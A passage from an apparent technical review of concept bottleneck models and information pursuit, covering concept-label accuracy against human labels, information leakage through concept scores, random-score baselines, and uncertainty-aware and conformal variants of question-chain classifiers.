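These scores are *macro* averages, in which a rare category counts as much as a common one. If they average over "yes" and "no" answers, as is usual, random guessing would score about 0.5 on faces and birds, so CLIP was only slightly better than guessing on birds.

The poor results on Shapes3d are surprising, because a red ball is easier to describe than a bird. Debole and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few images of this kind in training. They doubt that the concepts were the difficulty, since colours and shapes must be common in the training data. If they are right, the error rate on one kind of image is a poor guide to the error rate on another, and a hospital or a factory would have to measure it on a sample of its own images.

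The detector's excellent result on birds may be partly due to how it was run. If Debole and colleagues ran it only on the concepts listed for each image's class, as VLG-CBM does, and took each species' list from the human labels, it had almost no opportunity to give a wrong yes.

All three models are also much weaker than current ones. Debole and colleagues say a larger model, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, might label better, but they didn't test one because of the computing required. The best multimodal models of 2026 would therefore probably make fewer errors than either study reports.

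Some papers report a concept error without comparing the model's answers with people's. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the model's concept scores are from reference values, but for news photographs those values include similarity scores from CLIP. A low error on these photographs therefore means that one network has learned to reproduce another's scores. For birds, CLIP was first fine-tuned on human-labelled attributes, so human judgement indirectly influences the reference values. But the model also receives a text description generated from each image's attributes, which contains many of the answers.

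### How good the human labels are

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, give several reasons why it may not be. Annotators get tired, and some concepts are a matter of opinion. Training programs crop images at random to add variety, so an image labelled "red legs" may no longer show the legs. Penaloza and colleagues also cite a study that found wrong class labels on 12% of ImageNet's validation images of animals, and they expect concept labels to be worse.

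Random errors in the human labels make an answering model look worse than it is. If the model is wrong with probability $e$ and the human label with probability $h$, independently, they disagree with probability

$$d = e + h - 2eh.$$

Concept-QA disagreed with the evaluators on 13% of the ImageNet pairs. If 5% of the evaluators' labels were wrong, and their errors were independent of Concept-QA's, its true error rate would be $(0.13 - 0.05)/0.9$, or about 9%. But a hurried evaluator and Concept-QA could both mistake a patch of shadow for a black wing. If they shared enough errors like this, the true error rate could be higher than 13%.

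On birds, the voted labels have a different problem. Saralajew and colleagues found that they match the original labels on only about 82% of pairs. If the original labels are right, a model that described every photograph perfectly would score about 82% against the voted labels, while a model that recognised the species and gave its usual attributes would score 100%. Voted labels therefore can't test whether answers are faithful to the photograph, although most published concept accuracies for birds appear to rely on them.

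Other concepts have no clear boundary, such as "big lips" and "young" in CelebA's labels, or "a large, rotund body" in the lists from GPT-3. Two careful people can disagree about the same photograph without either being wrong, and a single yes-or-no label doesn't record that disagreement. For these concepts, it would be more informative to ask several people and check whether the model's probability is close to the share who said yes.

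Penaloza and colleagues also propose a training loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. It multiplies the usual correction from each label by the probability the network currently gives to the opposite answer. In their tests on three datasets, it did better than ordinary cross-entropy, with and without added noise. However, it mainly weakens labels that the network is unsure about or already agrees with. If the network is 95% sure that a label is wrong, the label still has 95% of its usual effect, even when the network is right.

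### Repair with a few hundred labelled images

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested how much a small number of human labels can improve the answers. Their method, VH-CBM, uses only CLIP's image embeddings, not its yes/no answers. It assumes that images with similar embeddings tend to share concepts, even if CLIP is bad at naming them.

The method has three steps:

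1. People label the concepts in a few images.
2. For each concept, a *Gaussian process* predicts the answer for a new image from the labelled images that are closest to it. It also estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. A linear classifier predicts the class from these concept predictions.

The influence of a labelled image with embedding $z_a$ on a new image with embedding $z_b$ depends on

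$$K(z_a, z_b) = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z_a - z_b\|^2}{2\rho^2}\right),$$

which falls quickly as the distance between them grows. Training sets $\rho$, which determines how far the influence of a label reaches, and $\alpha$, which sets the scale of the predictions.

Debole and colleagues began with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340. For their own method, they used the uncertainty estimates to decide which concepts to label next. The next table gives the macro F1 for the concepts, which here averages the F1 of the yeses and the F1 of the noes. Always answering no would score at most 0.47 on any of the four datasets. (Derma consists of photographs of skin lesions, and its seven concepts are the types of lesion.)

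| Method | Human-labelled images | Shapes3d | CelebA | Derma | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | none | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Label-free bottleneck | none | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| VLG-CBM | none | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 340 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| VH-CBM on CLIP | 340 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| VH-CBM on DINOv3 | 340 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
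| Ordinary bottleneck | all | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

(DINOv3 is an image network trained without labels, and is not the same as the detector Grounding DINO.)

Without human labels, the answers to the skin-lesion concept questions were no better than always answering "no". With 340 labelled images, VH-CBM did as well on these concepts as an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on all 7,000. With DINOv3 embeddings, though, a plain linear classifier trained on the same few labels did as well as VH-CBM's Gaussian process, or better, on CelebA and Derma.

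The result for birds is harder to interpret. If the labels are the voted ones, all images of a species have the same labels. In that case, a model that groups photographs by species can copy the labels from training images of the same species without checking for features such as red legs, and 340 random training images cover about 160 of the 200 species. An F1 of 0.89 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 93%, well above the 82% agreement between the vote and the people who labelled the individual photographs.

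The CelebA results also show the limits of human labels. An ordinary bottleneck with every label reached 0.77 on CelebA's faces, compared with 0.99 on Shapes3d, where a computer program produced both the images and the labels. Faces are harder, but vague concepts and inconsistent labels probably account for part of the difference.

These results also help explain some very low values in the 2025 paper for the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a model scores an image with the concept above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For LaBo on Shapes3d, the area is 0.31 in the 2025 paper and 0.72 in the 2026 paper, although the class predictions are equally good. The earlier values probably measure something else, such as the area under a precision–recall curve, rather than showing that the concepts did worse than guessing.

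Labelling time depends on the length of the question list. Labelling all 112 concepts in 340 bird photographs takes 38,080 judgements, or about 25 hours at the speed of the Concept-QA evaluators. Answering the 4,523 ImageNet questions for as many images would take 1.5 million judgements and more than 1,000 hours, unless the uncertainty estimates allowed people to skip most of them. Many concepts, such as "a family of penguins", might not appear in any of the 340 images. For long lists, it would make more sense to answer only the questions that the classifier asks most often.

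### Using models to judge explanations

Another way to reduce the cost of human judgement is to have models imitate it. For *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) first collected human opinions of explanations from three concept bottleneck models: the label-free model, VLG-CBM and the newer CBM-Suite. They used 100 images from each of three datasets: birds, Places365 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Annotators, mostly students, saw an image, its true class and the five strongest concepts from each of two models. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. With three pairs of models per image and three annotators per pair, there were 900 comparisons and 2,700 judgements.

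The annotators often disagreed. After Karadag and colleagues merged the two kinds of tie, all three annotators agreed on 31% of the comparisons, two of the three agreed on 56%, and all three differed on 12%. Two annotators picked at random would agree about half the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the three options at random.

Karadag and colleagues then had five small open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5 families rate each explanation separately from 1 to 9. The sum of the five ratings decides which explanation wins. They tried asking the models to compare two explanations directly, as people did, but swapping the order of the explanations changed 17% to 33% of the answers, depending on the model.

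| Comparisons included | Agreement with people | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear human preferences only | 70.7% | 50.0% |
| Human ties as well | 56.9% | 34.9% |
| Clear preferences, annotators unanimous | 83.3% | 50.0% |

The highest figure is based on very little data. The percentages that Karadag and colleagues report for the separate datasets match 20 correct comparisons out of 24, or 30 out of 36, which means at most 12 images. They also used the same human judgements to choose this panel of judges from 21 combinations of models and rating scales, so the other two figures may be slightly too high.

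Adding up five ratings helps partly because it breaks ties. A single model often gives two explanations the same rating, which counts as a mistake if people preferred one of them. When pairs that people judged equal are included, the larger Qwen model alone scores 57.5%, slightly better than the panel.

The panel ranked CaBM, which classifies images from written captions, first on birds and ImageNet. CaBM wasn't part of the human study, so nobody has checked whether people agree, and three of CBX-Bench's five authors also worked on CaBM. Good explanations and accurate labels don't always go together in the ranking, since V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy on the ImageNet images, 84.1%, and the lowest explanation score.

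In CBX-Bench, the annotators and the models both knew the true class and judged whether an explanation was useful. They didn't mark each concept as present or absent, so the benchmark doesn't directly measure answer faithfulness. An explanation that lists "black stripes" and "orange fur" for a white tiger could win, because both are typical of tigers.

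## Why correct labels do not show that the answers mean what they say

Concept-QA's answers were wrong for 13% of the sampled ImageNet pairs, yet chains built from its answers led to the right label for 68% of the photographs. High classification accuracy does not show that most answers are sound, because the last stage of these classifiers can learn to use whatever answers or scores it receives, even if they have little to do with the names of the concepts. Karadag and colleagues point out that accuracy is still the main measure researchers use to evaluate concept bottleneck models.

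### A score can be right and still give away the class

Suppose a concept bottleneck has to tell cats from dogs using a single concept, "has a tail". Every animal in the photographs has a tail, so the correct answer is always yes and can't distinguish the classes. After joint training, the model gives this concept a score of about 0.90 for dogs and 0.99 for cats. Every score rounds to yes, so concept accuracy is 100%. The second stage uses a cut-off of 0.95 to label every photograph correctly, so class accuracy is also 100%. But the explanation that an animal is a cat because it has a tail is worthless, since the dogs have tails too.

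This is *leakage*: information about the class passes through a concept score without belonging to the concept's meaning. Moreau and colleagues measure it by how much more the model's score $s_i$ for concept $i$ reveals about the class than the true label $t_i$ does, as a share of the entropy of the class:

$$\text{leakage}_i = \frac{I(s_i;Y) - I(t_i;Y)}{H(Y)}.$$

A negative result counts as zero. In the example, the score provides one bit about the class, the true label provides none, and $H(Y)$ is one bit, so the leakage is at its maximum of 1. Scores can also leak information about one another, as when the score for "red legs" gives more information about the beak than the legs themselves do. In the models that Moreau and colleagues examined, the two kinds of leakage tended to occur together, and scores for concepts that the models predicted poorly leaked more about the class.

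The usual training does not prevent this, because the loss rewards each score for predicting its concept and does not penalize anything else the score contains. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a test much like the one with the tails. In Shapes3d, the collection of computer-generated rooms, they used the object's colour and size as concepts and its shape as the class. There are four shapes, and neither colour nor size determines the shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck still got every concept and every shape right. Two other models, which round each concept to yes or no before predicting the class, got 29.7% of the shapes right, compared with about 25% for guessing.

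The difference was smaller on photographs. With 64 of GPT-3's concepts for CIFAR-10, the ordinary bottleneck reached 73.8% accuracy and the two rounding models reached 68.9% and 62.3%. On birds, the same three models reached 77.6%, 75.5% and 73.5%. Concepts for real photographs usually help identify the class, so the classifier gains less from leaked information.

Leakage also makes manual corrections unreliable. When Almudévar and colleagues replaced several concept scores with their true values, the ordinary bottleneck sometimes made more errors than before. Replacing a score corrects the mistake but also removes leaked information that the second stage had learned to depend on.

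A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the answers mean what they say either. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also counts bypasses, where information reaches the label by a route around the concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), for example, an energy-based model had the lowest average leakage of four designs by the formula above, 0.002 against 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, because it predicts the label from the image and depends little on its concepts.

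### Random scores classify almost as well

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept scores with meaningless numbers. They computed each "concept" as a randomly weighted sum of the entries in a trained image network's embedding, then trained a classifier on these sums and kept everything else fixed.

On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random scores and approached that of the same network with no bottleneck. Bottlenecks with named concepts were only slightly more accurate than those with the same number of random scores, whether the names came from GPT-3.5, ConceptNet or a labelled image collection. The pattern was the same for bird images, CIFAR-10 and a set of synthetic images.

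The explanation is mostly school algebra:

1. Each score is one linear equation about the embedding.
2. With as many independent equations as unknowns, one can solve for the embedding. If it has two entries, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the scores are $c_1 = 0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2$ and $c_2 = 0.8a_1 - 0.6a_2$, then $a_1 = 0.6c_1 + 0.8c_2$ and $a_2 = 0.8c_1 - 0.6c_2$. It makes no difference if someone has named the scores "striped" and "has a tail".
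3. Embeddings of real photographs seem to occupy only a small part of the space available to them. If they lie in a flat subspace with $m$ dimensions, $m$ scores are enough.
4. The classifier doesn't have to solve the equations as a separate step. Recovering the embedding takes weighted sums, and so does predicting the class from it, so a single layer of weights can do both.

In symbols, let the embedding be $a = Uz$, where $z$ has $m$ entries, let $P$ contain the random weights, and let $W$ be the weights of a linear classifier that works on the embedding. The scores are $c = Pa$, and

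$$Wa = W\,U\,(PU)^{\dagger}\,c,$$

where $^{\dagger}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves the equations. Everything in front of $c$ is one fixed matrix, which ordinary training can approximate without anyone intending it.

Assuming a flat subspace is a simplification. For a curved surface, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how well random projections preserve distances. The number of scores needed then grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of the embedding's length, although the classifier may need to be non-linear to use them. As a check, they trained a linear decoder to rebuild the embedding from the random scores, and its error fell steadily as they added scores.

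Srivastava and colleagues had already proved a weaker result that does not need the subspace. If the embedding has $d$ entries and there are $k$ random scores, the expected squared error in imitating a linear classifier with weights $w$ is at most

$$\lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 \quad \text{for } k < d,$$

and zero from $k = d$ onwards. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most. For an embedding of 512 numbers, 256 random scores halve the bound and 512 remove it.

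The same algebra applies to named concepts, because a CLIP score is also a weighted sum of the entries of the image embedding, once the embedding is scaled to length 1. Concept-QA uses CLIP embeddings with 512 entries, and the ImageNet list has 4,523 concepts, so the full set of scores probably determines the embedding, whatever the phrases mean. A classifier that uses all the scores can therefore be accurate for the same reason as one that uses random numbers.

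### Allowing only a few concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class, partly to prevent classifiers from rebuilding the embedding from hundreds of scores. At an NEC of 5, a classifier uses only five scores per class on average, so it can't do this. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5. The first four columns use a version of CLIP as the image network, and the last uses a ResNet-18.

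| Concept scores | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | Birds, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% | – |
| Label-free bottleneck | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP, the limit separates named concepts from random ones much better than unrestricted accuracy does. It fails in the last column, where random scores beat the label-free bottleneck by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM. One likely reason is that NEC limits how many scores are used for each species but not how many are available. The random baseline for birds has 512 scores, and training picks the five most useful for each species.

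NEC also does not measure what information a score contains. The classifier with the single concept "has a tail" has an NEC of 1, even though its only score leaks all the class information. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports that VLG-CBM still leaks because its training labels depend on the image's class.

A low NEC more clearly helps make the explanation complete. Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights for each bird species and counted how many predictions changed. Only 0.12% changed for VLG-CBM, which was trained with a limit of five, compared with 49% for the label-free bottleneck and 81% for LaBo, which were trained without a limit. The top five concepts of a model trained without a limit therefore leave out much of what decided the label.

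### Replacing the trained classifier with the correct rule

If a trained classifier can make up for meaningless scores, one can test the scores by removing the classifier. This requires images for which the correct rule from concepts to classes is known. Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which an object's shape, colour and texture determine its class. For example, a red, striped, square object belongs to the class "red striped square". There are 36 classes, so random guessing has an accuracy of 2.8%.

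They trained concept scores on several kinds of labels. For each set of scores, they measured class accuracy twice, first with a classifier trained on the scores and then with the correct rule instead of that classifier.

| Labels used to train the concept scores | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
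| Correct labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| DINOv3 similarity scores | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP similarity scores | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO detections | 85% | 100% | 4% |
| Correct labels, but for abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy does not measure the quality of the concept labels. When the correct rule replaces the trained classifier, accuracy falls from 99% to 54% with CLIP's labels, and from 100% to 4%, barely above guessing, with Grounding DINO's.

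Grounding DINO could get this result despite having the highest concept accuracy of the three models, 85%, because most concepts on the list are absent from any given object. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a detector that misses all three still gets most of the list right. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that the model struggled to detect these concepts. If its errors were spread evenly, it would have an 85% chance of getting each of the three properties right and would identify the class about 61% of the time.

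The last row has a different cause. Its labels were correct, but they described abstract patterns that look unlike the objects in the test. The scores were 98% accurate on the patterns and 77% on the objects. The same could happen to an answering model that learned "striped" from one image collection and then has to answer questions about another.

Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this kind of failure without concept labels for the new images. They train a simple classifier to tell which collection an embedding comes from and convert its error rate $\epsilon$ into a distance, $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. The distance ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess ($\epsilon = 0.5$), to 2, when it is always right. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a similar test with bird photographs.

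The same study separates leakage from wrong concept scores, since either can occur without the other. With correct labels, the concept error on Elements was zero, but a leakage measure was still 0.56 for the trained classifier, higher than the 0.41 for the version trained on abstract patterns. The correct rule ignores leaked information by definition, so it tests whether the concept scores are right, which is called answer faithfulness in question chains.

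### Why random errors cancel and systematic errors do not

In the row with 25% random noise, the correct rule gets 98% of the classes right. That seems too good, because a quarter of the labels are wrong, a larger share than in many automatically labelled datasets.

Random errors affect only some of the images that look alike. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, about three quarters of the images with stripes are labelled "yes" for stripes, and the best a network can do is predict 75% for them. For similar images without stripes, it predicts 25%. With a cut-off at 50%, the network answers correctly for both groups. On Elements, the scores matched 75% of the noisy labels but 98% of the true ones. However, the network does learn systematic errors. If a detector reports a boat whenever there is water, all images with water are labelled "boat", and the network learns to report a boat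 whenever it detects water.

Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for when wrong labels do no harm. Take a linear layer that predicts one concept from the features $f_j(x)$ of an embedding, and write $\hat{c}$ for its prediction, $\tilde{c}$ for the label from the vision-language model and $c^*$ for the true label. With the usual losses, the gradient for the weight on feature $j$ is proportional to the average of the prediction error times that feature. Training on the model's labels ends where

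$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{c} - \tilde{c})\,f_j\big] = 0.$$

The gradient that the *true* labels would give for the same weights is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{c} - c^*)\,f_j\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{c} - \tilde{c})\,f_j\big]}_{0} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c^*)\,f_j\big].$$

Only the last term remains. If it is zero for every feature, the weights are also the best ones for the true labels, because the loss is convex. The term is zero if the labels are perfect or if their errors have no linear relation to the features.

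Suppose half of 100 photographs show water, and one feature is 1 for water and −1 otherwise. The detector wrongly reports a boat in ten photographs. If all ten show water, the last term is $10/100 = 0.1$, so training on true labels would lower the weight on water. If the same ten errors are split evenly between photographs with and without water, the term is zero, and the errors only raise the overall rate of "yes".

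Schmalwasser and colleagues illustrate the condition with random flips, which don't quite satisfy it. A flip turns a true yes into a no and a true no into a yes, so the average error depends on the concept, and therefore on any feature that indicates the concept. This moves the predictions from 100% and 0% to 75% and 25%. The yes/no answers are still correct because the predictions stay on the same side of the cut-off, but the probabilities are wrong.

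The study also proposes measuring how systematic a model's errors are by their average correlation with the features. On Elements, this was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO scored best on this measure but did by far the worst under the correct rule. The correlation can't rank labelling models by itself because, unlike the gradient, it doesn't take the size of the errors into account.

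Elements consists of geometric shapes on white backgrounds, which are very different from the photographs these models were trained on, so the fall to 4% does not estimate how well Grounding DINO would do on ordinary photographs. The correct rule also magnifies errors, since one wrong property out of three gives the wrong class. On bird photographs, the errors of all three models were again significantly correlated with the features for the 50 attributes examined, while a random baseline's errors were not. Systematic errors therefore occur on real images too, but the experiment with the correct rule used only synthetic ones.

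### Attempts to close the leak

Almudévar and colleagues penalize any information a score contains besides its concept. For a yes/no concept, the penalty grows with the score's squared distance from 3 if the concept is present and from −3 if it is absent. The network also adds random noise to every score, which would hide a difference like the one between 0.90 and 0.99.

To measure the effect, the researchers left some properties of the images out of the concept list and trained a separate network to predict those properties from the scores. The table shows the share of the uncertainty about these properties that the scores removed, beyond what the concept labels explain. The version with the penalty uses the strongest penalty setting.

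| | Shapes3d | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed, ordinary bottleneck | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Uncertainty removed, with penalty | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% |
| Class accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | 100% | 73.8% | 77.6% |
| Class accuracy, with penalty | 30.1% | 70.5% | 73.5% |

On Shapes3d the penalty removes all the extra information, and accuracy falls to about the level that colour and size allow. On CIFAR-10 it removes almost none of the extra information, but accuracy still falls by 3 points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for varied images.

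Their measure can also miss a leak. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3d, the scores removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the left-out properties, the floor and wall colours. The classifier still got every shape right, so the scores must have contained the shape, which the measure doesn't cover.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related penalty and reports that leakage fell substantially, even with a large share of the concepts removed, and that class accuracy rose overall. This is hard to reconcile with the losses in the table unless the penalty also helps in some other way, such as by preventing overfitting.

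Moreau and colleagues add their leakage measure to the training loss as a penalty, the squared difference between how much information the score and the reference label carry about the class. They report much less leakage and the best balance between leakage and concept error. But the penalty is zero when the score is as informative about the class as the reference label. If a model produced that label, and the label already depends on the class, the penalty does not remove that information. Human labels avoid this problem, which is another reason to collect the few hundred that Debole and colleagues tested.

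### What this means for chains of yes/no answers

These experiments all tested bottlenecks that use numerical scores. A question chain has the same weakness, because its classifier network learns from the answering model's output and will use any pattern that predicts the class. But yes/no answers change what information can leak. The rest of this argument is inferred from the numbers rather than measured.

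Yes/no answers can leak the class only by being wrong. A score can be correct after rounding and still encode the class in its decimals, but a yes/no answer has no decimals. If the question is whether the animal has a tail and every animal has one, the only way to signal "dog" is to answer no, which a user can see is wrong. If every answer agreed with the image, the chain would contain only what the concepts themselves reveal.

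The number of answers also limits how much information a chain can carry, which is at most one bit per answer on average. V-IP's choice of questions adds no information because it depends only on earlier answers. Separating 1,000 equally likely classes takes about 10 bits, so a chain of 10 answers would have no spare capacity. The ImageNet chains average 49.6 answers, and most of their capacity could in principle hold information unrelated to the meaning of the concepts.

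The error rate gives a tighter bound. If an answer is wrong 13% of the time, it can add at most 0.56 bits to what the correct answer reveals, since that is the entropy of whether it is wrong. Over 49.6 questions, errors could add up to 28 bits, nearly three times what is needed to identify the class. Real errors won't form such an efficient code, so the true leakage should be far lower. The calculation only shows that short chains of yes/no answers limit leakage without ruling it out.

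Random questions can also be yes/no questions, where the answer is yes if the image lies on the positive side of a random direction in the embedding space. Two embeddings 60 degrees apart get different answers to a third of such questions, and two 30 degrees apart to a sixth. Images of one class tend to lie closer together, so their answers will be more alike, and a classifier can learn from that. It would need more of these questions than of random scores, because each answer gives less information. A V-IP classifier trained on random directions would be a useful baseline. The accuracy of a list of named concepts would be evidence for those concepts only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of a random list of the same size at the same chain length.

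There is reason to expect systematic errors from Concept-QA, because some errors in its pseudo-labels depend on the class, as with the grass behind the tiger, and the class can be predicted from the embedding. Concept-QA is not a linear layer, so the gradient condition doesn't strictly apply, but a flexible network can learn a predictable error at least as easily as a linear one.

The comparison with human judgement also suggests that most of the errors in Concept-QA's pseudo-labels were not random. If they had been, training should have averaged many of them out, but Concept-QA was only about as accurate as its pseudo-labels. On Elements, a network trained on randomly wrong labels was much more accurate than the labels.

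The bird dataset would allow a version of the correct-rule test for chains. One could train V-IP's classifier network on people's answers about individual photographs, then test it on the answering model's answers to the same questions. This network could not have learned patterns peculiar to the answering model's answers, so any drop in accuracy compared with the usual training would show how much the usual classifier depends on those patterns. The voted attribute labels would not suit this test, because they describe the species rather than the photograph.

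## Handling answers that may be wrong

In the shark example, a wrong "no" to whether the animal lives near water led the classifier to ask about snakes. The mistake used up as many as eight questions, but the classifier still identified the shark. It could recover because V-IP's classifier network learns from the answering model's own answers, so it can learn that a "no" about water doesn't rule out sharks. The false answer stays in the explanation, where it contradicts the later "yes" to "marine animal".

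A classifier can get a false answer without predicting the wrong label, and vice versa. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on a photograph of a melanoma. All of them give the right diagnosis, but one of four answers is false with the generative version of information pursuit, two of five with V-IP, and none of three with ReCAP, the paper's own method. On a knee x-ray, the generative version gets six true answers and still predicts the wrong grade of arthritis.

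Every method labels the melanoma correctly, and accuracy measures only the label. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues therefore also measure the share of test images whose explanation contains no false answer.

### Skipping or penalising uncertain answers

Information pursuit can already allow for a question that is often answered wrongly, as the noisy "feathers?" question showed. But an average error rate doesn't measure how reliable the answer is for a particular image. *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of abnormal lymph nodes in bowel cancer, which may be highly predictive in the training data. If the nodes aren't visible in one patient's scan, the answering model still returns a yes or a no, and V-IP treats it like any other answer.

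The remedy is to estimate how uncertain each answer is for each image. One estimate is the entropy of the answer's probability. The other is *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs the answering network several times with a random part of its units switched off. If the runs give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_S$ for "yes", with average $\bar p$, the uncertainty is

$$U = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_s(1-p_s) + \frac{1}{S}\sum_s (p_s - \bar p)^2.$$

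The first term is meant to capture ambiguity in the image, and the second gaps in what the network has learned. Multiplying out the squares shows that the sum is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. It is 0.25 whether every run returns 50% or half the runs return 0% and half return 100%. The main difference from entropy is therefore that the estimate averages over many runs. This averaging helped on Derm7pt, a collection of skin images, where dropout gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a right one about 85% of the time, compared with 75% for entropy.

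Nahiduzzaman and colleagues add these estimates to V-IP in two ways. EUAV-IP hides every answer whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold from the classifier network and leaves the querier unchanged. IUAV-IP instead gives the querier the uncertainty of every candidate answer, and its training loss includes a penalty for each false answer the querier selects:

$$\text{loss} = \text{V-IP loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of false answers selected}.$$

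Counting the false answers requires human concept labels for the training images.

They tested both on five medical datasets. The table gives accuracy for three of them, with the average number of questions in brackets. In the last column, the classifier used the human labels to discard every false answer, which is impossible in practice but shows how much there is to gain.

| Dataset | V-IP, every question | EUAV-IP | IUAV-IP | V-IP, true answers only |
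|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt (skin) | 81.2% (38) | 83.5% (23.7) | 90.4% (23.5) | 92.3% (32.6) |
| BrEaST (breast ultrasound) | 86.5% (7) | 88.1% (6.6) | 89.3% (7.0) | 89.4% (6.9) |
| OAI (knee x-rays) | 52.6% (10) | 51.3% (8.2) | 60.2% (7.2) | 71.8% (8.1) |

IUAV-IP closes most of the gap on Derm7pt and less than half on the knee data. The differences on BrEaST are smaller than the variation between runs.

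These gains don't come from the penalty alone, because IUAV-IP also has a new stopping rule. It stops asking questions once the top class is probable enough and its probability has hardly changed over the last few answers. On Derm7pt, accuracy was 82.2% with neither change, 81.3% with the penalty alone, 84.7% with the stopping rule alone and 90.4% with both. Only the combination gave a large gain, although the paper credits the penalty with the larger contribution.

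V-IP's querier chooses each question using only the earlier answers. IUAV-IP's querier also uses the uncertainties of all the answers for the image, including answers to questions it never asks, so its choice of question carries information about the image that the user can't see in the chain of questions and answers.

### Calibrated sets in place of entropy

Unreliable classifier probabilities also make the information gain computed from them unreliable. Chan and colleagues found this in dialogues with language models, which often give a wrong answer a probability close to 100%. Their method, conformal information pursuit, replaces entropy with the size of a *prediction set*, a list of classes built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

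The method uses calibration cases with known labels. For each case, the language model computes class probabilities from a random history of questions and answers. The program then picks the threshold that the true class's probability exceeds in about 90% of the cases, and the prediction set for a new case contains every class whose probability is above that threshold. If the model is often confident and wrong, the threshold has to be low and the sets become large. The method then asks the question whose answer should leave the smallest set on average.

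A known inequality connects set size to entropy:

$$H(Y \mid X) \le \lambda_\alpha + (1-\alpha_N)\log_2 \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)|.$$

Here $C(X)$ is the prediction set, $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate, and $\alpha_N$ is slightly smaller than $\alpha$ by an amount that depends on the number of calibration cases. The constant $\lambda_\alpha$ is the same for every question. With 20 classes, 100 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is about 1.04 bits, so the bound still allows about that much uncertainty when every prediction set contains a single class. Because the method minimises an upper bound on the entropy, it may not select the question that minimises the entropy itself.

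Ideally, each history would have its own threshold, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Chan and colleagues instead use one threshold for all histories of the same length, so the 90% guarantee holds on average over random histories but may fail for a particular one.

The method was tested on a game of Twenty Questions with 20 animals, in which Llama-3.1-8B made up the questions and guessed the animal. When the replies were free text, accuracy rose from 65% with ordinary information pursuit to 83% with the method. When the replies were yes or no, it rose from 31% to 37%, and the results varied by 11 points between runs. On medical exam questions, the method beat ordinary information pursuit in internal medicine and paediatrics but not in neurology. The neurology calibration set had only 36 cases, and the prediction sets contained the right answer less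 often than intended.

Chan and colleagues leave a guarantee on errors to future work. The method corrects the class probabilities but does not check the answers. If the calibration histories contained typical false answers, the prediction sets would grow to allow for them, but the method would not mark the "no" about water as doubtful.

### Abstention as a third answer

An answering model can also return "unknown" instead of yes or no. *IP-CRR* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about whether each of 520 facts is true to classify written radiology reports. A language model, Flan-T5, returns "unknown" if the report doesn't contain the answer, for example because it never mentions the size of the heart. The classifier did better than a concept bottleneck model on all six findings tested.

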